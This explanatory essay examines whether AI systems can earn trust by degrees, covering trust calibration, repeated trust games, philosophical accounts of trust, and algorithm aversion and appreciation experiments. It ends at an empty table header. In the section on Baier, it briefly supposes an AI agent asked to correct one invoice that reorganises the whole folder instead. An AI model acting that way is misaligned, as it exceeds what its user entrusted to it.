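# Can AI systems earn trust by degrees? Social feedback, calibrated trust and the all-or-nothing standard for software

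## What trust, reliance and permission mean

A new bookkeeper at a small firm usually starts with work that a colleague checks, such as entering invoices. After some months the colleague checks less often, then the owner lets her pay suppliers up to a limit, and eventually she signs off the accounts. Nobody at the firm could say exactly when they came to trust her. By contrast, the operating system either lets an accounting program open the folder of bank statements or blocks it, and a year of correct calculations doesn't earn the program partial access.

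Two common claims contrast people with software, and lately with artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that people trust one another by degrees but trust software completely or not at all. The second is that people change in response to praise, complaint and lost confidence, whereas an AI system cannot respond to how others see it. Researchers can test both claims, but only after they distinguish several things that people call "trust" in everyday speech.

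### An attitude and an act

In *Trust in automation*, the industrial engineers Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on trust between people and considered how much of it applies to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Trust is relevant only when the person depends on the agent.

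Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while other scholars have defined it as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See distinguish these using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Reliance, the act of using or following a system, is a behaviour, so trust doesn't always lead to it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect the decision. A log of how often people use a system therefore records reliance, and anyone who wants to know about trust has to infer it or ask the users.

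Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in the other party, such as competence and honesty, that would justify trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See give cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers might have brought.

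Two parts of calibration, resolution and functional specificity, bear directly on the all-or-nothing claim. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions. For example, a pilot might trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land. A person who trusted software only completely or not at all would have poor resolution, because they would have only two levels of trust to cover every level of capability. If they also passed a single verdict on the whole program, their trust would have low functional specificity too.

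### What trust rests on

The best-known account of what makes people trust each other is *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It reduces a long list of candidate qualities to three: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Integrity is keeping to principles the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence is wanting to do good to that person in particular, apart from any personal gain.

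They use the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A manager may know the company well and have a spotless reputation, but the employee may still hesitate to tell this manager about her mistakes, because the manager has no special attachment to her and might use the information for the company's good at her expense. A kind manager who does not know how the company works could seriously damage her career. Predictability alone does not create trust either. If staff can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news, they will keep it from him.

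Lee and See set out three parallel bases for trust in automation.

| Basis of trust in automation | What a person considers | Counterpart in Mayer and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | What the system does, and how reliably it has done it so far | Ability |
| Process | How the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Integrity |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether this use falls within their intent | Benevolence |

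The last row fits less well than the others. A mentor's benevolence is their own goodwill towards one protégé, whereas an autopilot's purpose is what its designers intended. That purpose supports trust only if the operator can find out what they intended.

How well trust lasts also depends on its basis. Drawing on studies of human relationships, Lee and See report that trust can be quite stable when it has several bases and volatile when it has only one, and that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. If a user knows nothing about a program except its results so far, a bad result would probably reduce their trust sharply, whether or not they hold any special beliefs about machines.

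In both schemes the qualities come in degrees. Mayer and colleagues write that trustworthiness "should be thought of as a continuum", and they think the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" For example, an employee with strong technical skills may deserve to be trusted with an analysis but not with an important customer.

### How trust grows between two people

Economists' standard measure of trust is the trust game, an exchange of money introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Suppose two strangers begin with $10 each. The sender passes $6 to the receiver, and the experimenter triples it, so the receiver gets $18. She then decides how much to return, and may return nothing. If she returns $8, the sender finishes with 10 − 6 + 8 = $12 and the receiver with 10 + 18 − 8 = $20, so both are better off than if he had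 sent nothing. If she returns nothing, he finishes with $4 and she with $28.

The sender profits whenever the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled sum. Human receivers return slightly more than that on average. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026), which tests language models on the game, cites a human average of 37.2% from an earlier meta-analysis. At that rate, the sender gets back about $6.70 for the $6.

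Berg and colleagues had each pair play only once to keep reputation out of the game, but seeing trust grow requires the same two people to play again. King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues (2005), in *Getting to Know You*, recruited 48 pairs of anonymous players, who kept the same roles for ten rounds while lying in brain scanners. The sender received 20 new units each round and could send any part of them. The size of the last repayment barely predicted changes in the sum sent (a correlation of 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the latest rise or fall in repayment did little better (0.10). The best predictor, at 0.31, was what the researchers call reciprocity, meaning whether the receiver had answered the sender's previous move in kind, more generously, or less so. Senders' trust thus loosely followed how their partners had treated them, with a correlation that accounts for only about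 a tenth of the variation.

The receivers adjusted too, and more strongly. Changes in what they repaid had a correlation of 0.56 with the sender's reciprocity. King-Casas and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the game. A sender who gets nothing back can keep his 20 units every round, but a receiver earns nothing unless the sender keeps sending, so she has good reason to watch how he responds to her. In a further experiment with 21 pairs, the researchers asked receivers to guess the next investment. The share of guesses within one unit of the actual amount rose over the rounds, so the receivers were learning to predict the people who trusted them.

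The meta-analysis *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* cites several other experiments with the same general pattern, in which participants raised or lowered their investments depending on how much and how often a partner paid back. Some studies in this literature pair a live participant with a fictitious partner whose repayments follow a program, so only the sender can adjust.

Goodwill that grows over repeated rounds can fall as the end of the game approaches. In the seven-round version in *Trusting Behavior in a Repeated Investment Game* (Cochard, Nguyen Van and Willinger, 2004), the sums sent and the shares returned rose until the fifth round and then dropped sharply. Most receivers kept the money in the last two rounds. Adolescent pairs in *It takes two* likewise invested more and more up to the midpoint and then less, as players began to expect a betrayal near the end. At least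 some of the receivers' earlier generosity, then, was an investment in being trusted again, and that reason for generosity disappeared when no further rounds remained. A sender looking at the first five rounds could hardly have told whether a receiver was being generous for that reason.

### Three things that can be all-or-nothing

The claim that people trust software completely or not at all could refer to an attitude, a single act of reliance, or a permission, and these work differently.

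An all-or-nothing attitude would be a psychological peculiarity in which a person regards a system as either flawless or useless. Researchers call one version of it the perfect automation schema, and experiments can test whether people hold it.

An all-or-nothing act is much more common, and an observer can learn little from it about the attitude behind it. Mayer and colleagues propose that a person compares their level of trust with the risk they see, and acts only if the trust is greater. On this account, trust can vary by degree even though the person either acts or doesn't.

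Suppose the owner of the bookkeeper's firm applies a rule like theirs to an AI program that files invoices and pays suppliers. She believes it gets nine jobs in ten right, and leaving it unchecked saves her two minutes a job. A misfiled invoice takes ten minutes to fix, so on average she gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 minutes and loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute, and she lets it file unchecked. A wrong payment takes an hour to fix, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes against the same gain of 1.8, and she checks every payment. She trusts the program equally on both tasks but relies on it for only one. Over the next months her confidence in its payments rises from 90% to 95%, but she keeps checking them because leaving them unchecked saves time on average only above about 97%. When her confidence passes that point, she stops. A colleague who watched only what she did would have seen her check every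 payment and then suddenly check none, and might well have concluded that she trusts software all or nothing.

Reliance can also have degrees. The owner could check one payment in five, and a sender in the trust game can send any amount from nothing to everything. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance "is often a more graded process" in systems with many modes, though they treat it as switching automation on or off to keep their discussion manageable.

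A permission is a rule that allows or forbids a program to perform a kind of action. For any one action the rule is binary, as with the accounting program and the locked folder. The bookkeeper is also subject to binary rules, which determine whether her key opens the safe and whether her signature is valid for a given payment. Her standing grew because the owner added such rules one after another. An owner can do the same for a program, letting it read files before it may change them, or act alone in one folder and ask first in the next. The comparison at the start makes the difference look larger than it is, because it sets a person's whole history of permissions beside a single permission of a machine.

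Permission is also weak evidence of trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate with someone they distrust when outside controls remove the risk. Similarly, the owner might let a program she distrusts work on a copy of her files. They add that strong controls can stop trust from forming, because observers attribute good conduct to the controls. If a bookkeeper has never had the chance to steal, for example, her employer can't tell from her record whether she would.

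### The two questions

In the repeated trust game, the sender adjusts to the receiver's record and the receiver adjusts to how the sender treats her. Mayer and colleagues explicitly limit their model to the sender's side, one party's trust in another, but they mention earlier work on the receiver's side, some of which describes a harmful cycle. An employee whose supervisor watches her closely may take this as a sign of distrust and cheat him when she gets the chance, and the supervisor, expecting this, keeps watching her. Social feedback, meaning signals of how others have received one's conduct, can therefore change a person for the worse.

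With machines, the two sides become separate questions. One is whether people come to trust a reliable program more and an unreliable one less, by roughly the right amount. The other is whether the system changes what it does in response to being trusted, corrected or distrusted. For example, a driver can learn how much to trust a fuel gauge that reads high, but the gauge will go on reading high. A program might also change with every complaint it receives while its users trust it as much as they did on the first day.

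## Whether an AI system can take part in a relationship of trust

People who deny that anyone can trust an AI system usually think of trust as a relationship between two parties. Beyond any concern about mistakes, they doubt that a machine can be one of those parties. Whether they are right depends partly on how AI systems behave, which researchers can observe, and partly on what trust between people involves, which philosophers still dispute.

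### Predictability and norms

Mark Bailey made the case against in a 2023 essay for The Conversation, which also appeared as Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*. He has many kinds of system in mind, from facial recognition and credit scoring to programs that write poetry. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Trust requires predictability, because a person who trusts someone must be able to anticipate what they will do. (Conceptual)
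2. Many AI systems contain so many adjustable numbers, trillions in some cases, that people often cannot tell why they decide as they do, and the systems cannot explain themselves either. (Empirical)
3. AI systems therefore fail the requirement of predictability. (Inference)
4. Trust also requires norms, because people expect others to act as they should as well as in the way they usually do. (Conceptual)
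5. Human beings adjust their conduct to ethical standards and to how others see them. (Empirical)
6. AI systems do neither, because their training data fix a largely static picture of the world. (Empirical)
7. AI systems therefore lack the qualities that would make them worthy of trust. (Inference)

Bailey gives the example of a self-driving car that would endanger its passengers by swerving to avoid a child. A human driver could explain the choice afterwards, but nobody can find the car's reasons by looking through its parameters.

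But people can often predict what they cannot explain. Taxi passengers cannot inspect the driver's brain, and she can explain a swerve only after it happens. They get into the car because she and other drivers have mostly driven safely, and a self-driving car can have such a record too. Bailey's partial answer is that people can predict one another because they share the same human experience. That would matter most in a rare emergency, when a record of ordinary driving is little help and passengers have to assume that the driver would react much as they would.

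The claim that AI systems do not adjust is weaker. Bailey is right that a model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed while people use it, but its behaviour can still change. A language model's reply depends on its context, the text it has before it, which may include a complaint the user has just typed. In simulated trust games in *Social Priors* (2026), specially trained language models sent nothing to a partner whose record showed three rounds of exploitation. So the claim is false of AI in general, though it remains roughly true of some systems Bailey lists, such as credit-scoring models, which will not usually score an applicant differently because he has complained about his last score.

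Even a system that does adjust may not meet Bailey's requirement about norms. A good accountant changes a figure when a client shows her that it is wrong, but refuses when the client only wants a smaller tax bill. A program that made both changes would be responding to how others received its work, but we wouldn't say it had grasped the standards of accounting. This part of the argument depends on which complaints change the system's behaviour, and Bailey's point about static training doesn't settle that.

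His two requirements can also conflict. The more readily a system changes in response to its users, the less its record helps them predict what it will do next week. People face the same difficulty with one another, but they have some idea how a colleague is likely to take criticism.

### Goodwill and betrayal

The philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust requires more than predictability. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits. In her account, people who trust someone rely on that person's goodwill towards them, and so accept that the person could harm them but do not expect it.

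Baier's other example is a food shop where someone has poisoned goods on the shelves. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners away, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. They trust him only if they also count on him to want his customers unharmed, though reliance and trust often mix.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies this view to medicine. It argues that patients can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it because, unlike a human clinician, it has no goodwill towards them and no motivation to act in their interests. On this view, patients could not trust a diagnostic program even if it were right more often than any doctor and changed after every correction. A thermostat also responds whenever its owner turns the dial, and nobody credits it with goodwill. Evidence that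 AI systems adjust therefore does not undermine Baier's distinction. The distinction excludes AI from trust only with the further premise that AI has no motives of the right kind. Behaviour is poor evidence about motives even in people, as the receivers who stopped repaying near the end of the trust games showed.

Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out several objections to this requirement. People seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Such cases have led philosophers to other accounts of trust, some of which set conditions that a machine could meet more easily.

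Karen Jones once held a version of the goodwill view but is now among the philosophers who define trustworthiness by responsiveness to trust. On this view, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al uses her work to argue that AI fails this test. A trustworthy friend keeps a secret because someone trusted her with it. Cars don't become less likely to break down when their drivers count on them, and YouTube's algorithm won't recommend better videos to people who trust it. Al adds that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn doesn't change the routes it gives later.

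This is largely a claim about behaviour, so evidence could overturn it. Suppose a chatbot checks its answer more carefully when a user writes that she will rely on it for a decision about her medicine. Al could reply that the program merely reacts to some words, whereas a friend understands what it means for someone to depend on them. But he accepts that people can trust dogs, so long as the dog responds to that trust, and a dog presumably has no concept of obligation. He would therefore need some further reason to exclude a program that took more care when people depended on it.

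Katherine Hawley's account gives even less weight to motive. She argues that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their reasons. Commitments can come from a role and need not be explicit. With AI, the difficulty is working out who has the commitment. If a company sells a program as a tax adviser, the commitment to give sound tax advice seems to belong to the company, so a customer who trusts anyone in Hawley's sense probably trusts the company.

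People may still feel betrayed by a machine. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, an online publication of the business school INSEAD, links the agency people perceive in an AI system to betrayal aversion, a reluctance to risk betrayal. It suggests that designers could raise or lower perceived agency to change how much people trust the system. That would change how users feel after a failure without giving the system any new motive, so feeling betrayed cannot show that a betrayal took place.

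One part of Baier's account applies to AI whether or not a machine can have goodwill. People entrust others with particular things, and with some discretion over how to look after them. A babysitter who starts painting the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted untrustworthily, even if she meant well, because the parents left her in charge of the child and not the decoration. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, can go wrong in the same way if its user asks it to correct one invoice and it reorganises the whole folder. Baier says that normal people pick up the cues that mark the limits of what others have entrusted to them. Programs might also vary in how well they do this, and correction could improve them.

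### The company behind the service

In *AI and Trust*, a 2023 talk at Harvard, the security technologist Bruce Schneier accepts that people can trust machines in one sense but warns against trusting them in another. He separates interpersonal trust, which rests on knowing someone's character and intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave reliably. Someone who wants a parcel taken across town can ask a friend, relying on morals and reputation, or pay the post office, relying on laws and security technologies. Those laws and technologies work even when people don't know each other, so they can support a worldwide delivery service.

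Schneier considers it a category error to treat an AI service as a friend. People already make this mistake with companies, but they are more likely to make it with a chatbot because it converses in ordinary language and may know a great deal about them. The mistake benefits whoever controls the service. If a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user cannot easily tell whether it is the best one for her or the hotel pays the AI company a commission. Schneier calls such services double agents because they appear to work for the user while also working for their corporate owners.

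Schneier's warning becomes more urgent if AI systems do adjust to people. He expects assistants to notice their users' moods, and companies to shape an assistant's personality around whatever each user responds to. Such a service would be easier to mistake for a friend but would still depend just as much on its owner. In a 2025 version of the talk, he also warns about outsiders who tamper with AI systems, and lists manipulating the feedback a system receives as one possible attack. An attacker could do this by sending dishonest complaints to a system that learns from them.

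Schneier's division is not entirely clean. He lists reputation among the supports of interpersonal trust, yet he explains why strangers can safely share an Uber ride partly by saying that both are competing for star ratings. Like a company's AI system, a human financial adviser who earns commission is something of a double agent, but her clients may still know her well and have good reason to trust her. The conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the company's product, but it doesn't show that a machine could never be a party to trust. Schneier's reason for that claim is a separate one, that AIs are not people and have no agency.

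He wants governments to regulate the companies that control AI, and he suggests modelling the rules on the fiduciary duties of doctors, lawyers and accountants, which oblige them to act in their clients' interests. He argues that a human being is always responsible for what an AI system does, though he allows that this may change. Al also concludes that people should trust and blame the developers and the institutions that use AI.

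That conclusion holds even if a system learns from blame, because changing one's conduct is only part of being accountable for it. Suppose the program that pays suppliers sends $2,000 to the wrong account. After a correction it may never repeat the mistake, but the right supplier still hasn't been paid. The program has no money of its own, so a person or a company has to cover the loss. A bookkeeper who makes the same error can also owe an apology and lose her job, and her employer may have to pay as well.

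Some recent writers treat trust in AI as mainly a relationship with people and institutions, in which the machine plays a smaller part. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes it as trust in relationships that AI mediates, in which a user depends indirectly on developers, deployers and lawmakers. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) similarly regard trustworthiness as a property of a network in which human agents play a fundamental role, and not of the artefact alone. On both views, an AI system takes part in a relationship of trust roughly as a bank's cash machine does, although it can do far more to shape the relationship. A 2025 doctoral thesis, *Trusting as a Moral Act*, also grounds trust in moral responsibility but concludes that this kind of trust still applies when the trusted party is an AI system. These views differ on whether the trusted party must be the one that bears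 the responsibility.

### Automation that adjusts to the person

Engineers who study automation have a more practical interest in the relationship. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, argue that research has concentrated on calibrating people's trust to what a system can do, and has neglected how people can influence the system in return. Lee also co-wrote Lee and See, so the criticism covers work he helped to start. They argue that as automation becomes more capable, its operators increasingly work alongside it, and its ability to respond to them and resolve conflicting goals may then matter more than its reliability.

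Chiou and Lee's framework has four parts: the decision situation, the signs that the parties exchange (semiotics), the sequence of their interactions, and their strategies. In the repeated trust game, a researcher interested only in calibration would study the sender, whereas one using their framework would study how each player responds to the other. Chiou and Lee conclude that designers should aim to support "a process of trusting through automation responsivity" rather than to maximise trust or even calibrate it.

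Responsivity is abstract, and engineers need something they can build and test. Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, define it as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations, within a specific set of goals. They propose five working criteria, which the last column of the table applies to the invoice program at the bookkeeper's firm.

| Criterion | What a responsive system does | A possible case |
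| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Has the resources for the task, and gives timely notice when it lacks them | It warns the owner, before payment is due, that it cannot read a scanned invoice |
| Human-centredness | Anticipates the person's needs and notices when they miss a signal | It repeats a fraud warning that she has overlooked |
| Collaboration | Makes the division of work clear and takes the initiative where appropriate | It prepares payments unprompted and leaves approval to her |
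| Contextualisation | Monitors its surroundings, including feedback from the person | It files differently after her complaint about last week's folders |
| Prioritisation | Puts shared goals ahead of its partner's own when they conflict | It keeps to the firm's payment limit when the bookkeeper wants to clear a backlog |

A system could meet all five criteria without having any goodwill. It could not just react to complaints, though, because several of the criteria require it to act before anyone complains. The criterion on prioritisation also rules out simply pleasing the user. In Chiou and Jessica Lee's example, a commander's goals should prevail over those of the person working with the machine. That is sensible in an army, but it limits how far the person can confide in the system. They would have reasons for caution similar to those of the employee in Mayer and colleagues' example,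 who hesitates to confide in a manager.

The criteria are still provisional. The project team used its own expertise to list 15 issues and grouped them under the five headings. It then searched the research literature, found 2,981 relevant titles and selected 315 for full review. Chiou and Jessica Lee report substantial support for each criterion, but they have yet to turn the list into a scoring scheme and test it on people. It is not yet known whether a system that scores well would deserve more trust, or whether its users would trust it the right amount.

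A small experiment gives some reason to keep those two apart. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had participants work with a small talking robot to solve a mystery about a missing laboratory robot. In one task, participants had five minutes to pick a culprit from 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In another, they had ten minutes to work out the missing robot's location from technical logs, and the talking robot could offer only general advice because it did not have the answer. Some participants worked with a neutral robot that gave basic guidance and otherwise helped when asked. Others worked with a robot that monitored them for signs of hesitation or frustration, offered encouragement and suggested ways forward.

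When communication with the robot worked well enough, participants reported significantly more trust in the responsive version, but they were not reliably more accurate with it. Chiou and Lee could take this as a sign that trust depends on the interaction as well as on results. Schneier could conclude instead that encouraging words lead people to trust a robot more than its performance warrants. Heron and Lau's study cannot show which reading is right, because it was a pilot with a modest sample, and dropouts prevented them from assigning people to the two robots entirely at random.

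Some research on calibration does consider the relationship. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes earlier work by de Visser and colleagues on "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that builds up between two parties and helps to predict how well calibrated trust becomes over time. In that work, the history of the relationship helps determine calibration, so a designer could reasonably care about both.

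### The objection to calibration as a goal

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, doubt that calibrated trust is the right aim for many decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, and the tool is correct. The path has no trees for shelter, the storm gets worse, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. A study that measured reliance on correct advice would still count the hiker's decision to follow the tool as a success.

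Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, a person can list the possible states and their consequences, and can in principle learn the probabilities. In a large world, some of this is unknowable, and the person may not be sure what they are trying to achieve. The owner of the bookkeeper's firm was in a small world when she decided whether to check the program's payments, because she knew how many minutes a check took and how many a mistake wasted. If she asked an AI system whether to open a second office, she could not list everything that might follow, and years later she might still not know whether she had chosen well.

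Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits her decision about payments because calibration requires a correct answer to compare with the system's output, and that decision has one. Calibration also requires a stable standard, but in a long exchange an AI system may change what its user believes or wants, and so change the standard by which she judges its advice. The method also assumes that the question is already fixed. The hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone with more experience, but a study of whether people accept recommendations does not examine those choices.

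Benk and Sokol describe the hiker's problem at several levels. At the lowest, the hiker chooses a path. At the next, the hiker chooses how to decide, using one of the strategies listed by Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, such as following a rule, taking small steps or delegating to someone else. Taking an AI system's advice is a form of delegating, so calibration helps with only one of several strategies. At the highest level, the hiker works out which goals and options matter. They want AI tools to help people at these higher levels, with the person and the tool working out together what is uncertain.

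Benk and Sokol's hiking case is a stronger objection to how researchers usually measure calibration than to calibration as Lee and See define it. A hiker whose trust had what Lee and See call functional specificity would believe the tool about distance without assuming that it had considered shelter. Making that assumption would be overtrust, which is a failure of calibration and not a reason to stop seeking it. But experiments that present isolated recommendations and count how often participants accept them would miss this mistake.

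They also respond to a rival proposal from Guo and colleagues, who measure reliance with statistical decision theory. They argue that this method works only where someone has already specified the decision problem and the value of each outcome. They may be right, but they present no experiment of their own and don't estimate how many of the decisions people bring to AI systems meet that condition. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and object only to its use as a general framework.

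Their difficulty would remain even if the system changed after correction, because someone must first know what to correct. The injured hiker can complain about the left path, but nobody knows what would have happened on the right one. If the tool learned from the complaint to avoid short paths in storms, it might send the next hiker on a longer route through the lightning.

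## Whether people hold software to an all-or-nothing standard

A single mistake is a good reason to stop using some software. If a calculator shows 7 × 8 = 54, it will presumably show 54 again tomorrow, because an ordinary program does the same thing whenever it gets the same input. Its owner can't tell which other calculations it gets wrong, so she would be sensible to stop using it. A person who writes 54 has probably slipped and will correct it on a second look. Someone who has learned from calculators that an error means a fault might well apply the same rule to every machine.

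The rule works badly for programs that make predictions. Even the best possible formula for forecasting students' grades will get some wrong, so a wrong forecast doesn't mean the formula is broken. The all-or-nothing claim is most interesting for systems like this, because the standard would lead people to stop using something useful.

### The perfect automation schema

In the early 2000s the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues proposed that people carry a ready-made picture of how machines behave, which they called the perfect automation schema. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, summarise the idea and the reasoning behind it. Broken into steps, it runs as follows:

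1. A person who starts using an automated aid expects it to perform almost perfectly, and so trusts it more than they would trust a human helper.
2. The aid makes a mistake that the person notices.
3. The person makes allowances for human error, because they know that they make mistakes themselves, but they expect a working machine to make none. They conclude that this one doesn't work.
4. Their trust drops sharply, to below the level they would give a human helper after a similar mistake.

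If people apply the schema, they should start out trusting a machine more than a person, and lose more trust in the machine after the same mistake. A drop in trust after an error is not evidence for the schema by itself, because it is reasonable to trust any helper less after seeing it fail.

### People who had seen the algorithm miss

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people are harder on machines than on people. In its first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as a business school's admissions officer. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each one's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

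The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the right answers. A third made their own forecasts and saw the model's alongside them, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all of the next ten applicants. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

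The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts, but people who had seen its results chose it less often than people who had not. Even those who had compared the two sets of forecasts, and had mostly seen the model do better, tended to choose their own. The same thing happened in two experiments in which people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, even though their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

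In the first experiment, people who had seen only the model's results also had less confidence in it, rating it 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people abandon an algorithm more readily than a person who makes the same mistake. They use the term "algorithm aversion" for the resulting preference for a worse human forecaster.

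This is good evidence of a double standard but weaker evidence of an all-or-nothing one. The choice was all-or-nothing because the researchers offered only two options. Participants' confidence in the model fell by about half a point, which left them roughly as confident in it as in themselves, and most people who felt equally confident in both bet on the human. A moderate loss of confidence could therefore change the decision, much as a small gain in confidence ended the firm owner's checks on her payments program. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Someone who thought the algorithm was broken would have little reason to use it with only slight changes.

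Participants in the 2015 experiments also estimated how accurate the forecasts were. The table compares the estimates of people who had seen no results with those of people who had seen the results of the forecaster they were judging. The true figures for the applicants can be calculated from the average bonuses.

| What participants estimated | Had seen no results | Had seen results | True figure |
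| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's forecasts within five percentiles (applicants) | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Their own forecasts within five percentiles (applicants) | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| States the model would rank exactly, out of 50 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| States they would rank exactly themselves, out of 50 | 17 | 8 | 2 |

People who had seen the model make mistakes still greatly overestimated its accuracy. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had become better calibrated but was still too high. On the airline task, they also cut their estimates of their own exact rankings by about half, the same proportion as for the model.

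Lower estimates of the model's accuracy explain only part of the aversion. In the first admissions experiment, people who had seen only the model's results estimated that 28% of its forecasts and 33% of their own would be within five percentiles of the correct answer, so by those estimates they would earn more by betting on themselves. On the airline task, however, people who had seen the model's results still expected its errors to be smaller than their own. In the larger airline experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts. Of those who hadn't seen it perform, 63% bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. The eight-point difference shows some aversion, but most people in this group who had seen the model make mistakes still bet on it.

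Participants' views about learning may help to explain why a machine's errors count for more. They thought a human forecaster was better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that is right, a machine's error will recur while a person's may not, which is the reasoning that justifies throwing out the calculator. They were right about this model, because it was a fixed formula. The same belief would lead people to give up too early on a system that does learn from correction. However, these questions were exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether the belief affected anyone's choice.

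### Advice from an algorithm with no record

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looks like the opposite result. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice that the answer was 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses.

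The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Participants moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way towards advice from the algorithm, and 30% of the way towards identical advice from people. With advice of 163 pounds, a 45% shift takes a first guess of 143 to 152. Participants also gave the algorithm's advice more weight when they forecast the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and even when they predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date (38% against 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, the researchers on average expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

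Logg and colleagues point out that the two papers are compatible, because their own participants had no information about the algorithm's past accuracy. Neither did the control groups in the earlier experiments, and those groups either preferred the model or had no clear preference. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing any results, 66% of participants chose the algorithm's estimate over their own, and 88% chose it over another participant's. Together, these findings suggest that people start out favouring an algorithm and lose some of that preference when they see it make mistakes. The schema predicts roughly this pattern, though Logg and colleagues also cite an older study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err.

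The papers also differ in what the algorithm was compared with. Most participants in *Algorithm Aversion* chose between the model and themselves, and people tend to give their own opinions too much weight whoever is advising them. The gap between 88% and 66% suggests how much this matters. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, which made them less accurate when the advice came from an algorithm. Their treatment of the algorithm's advice alone might have looked like a distrust of machines in particular.

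Weight on advice can also measure partial reliance. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm had averaged 314 people's estimates. The researchers reckoned that participants should then have replaced their own guess with the algorithm's answer. Participants had not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake, but on average they moved only about a third of the way towards its answer. This average could hide a split between people who adopted the advice whole and people who ignored it, so the result doesn't rule out all-or-nothing users.

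### One mistake by a person or a machine

The schema describes a reliable aid that makes a conspicuous mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' admissions task, participants instead saw a run of forecasts that missed by about 23 percentiles on average. The 2022 experiments by Rieger and colleagues came closer to what the schema describes. More than 800 people took part in one of three simulated tasks, assessing loans, examining X-rays for malignant cells, or estimating how reactive the containers in a chemical plant were. A helper recommended an answer each time, and the participant made the final decision. The researchers introduced the helper as an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. Half the participants received only correct recommendations, and the other half saw one obvious failure.

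| Average trust score (higher means more trust) | AI | Conventional system | Human expert |
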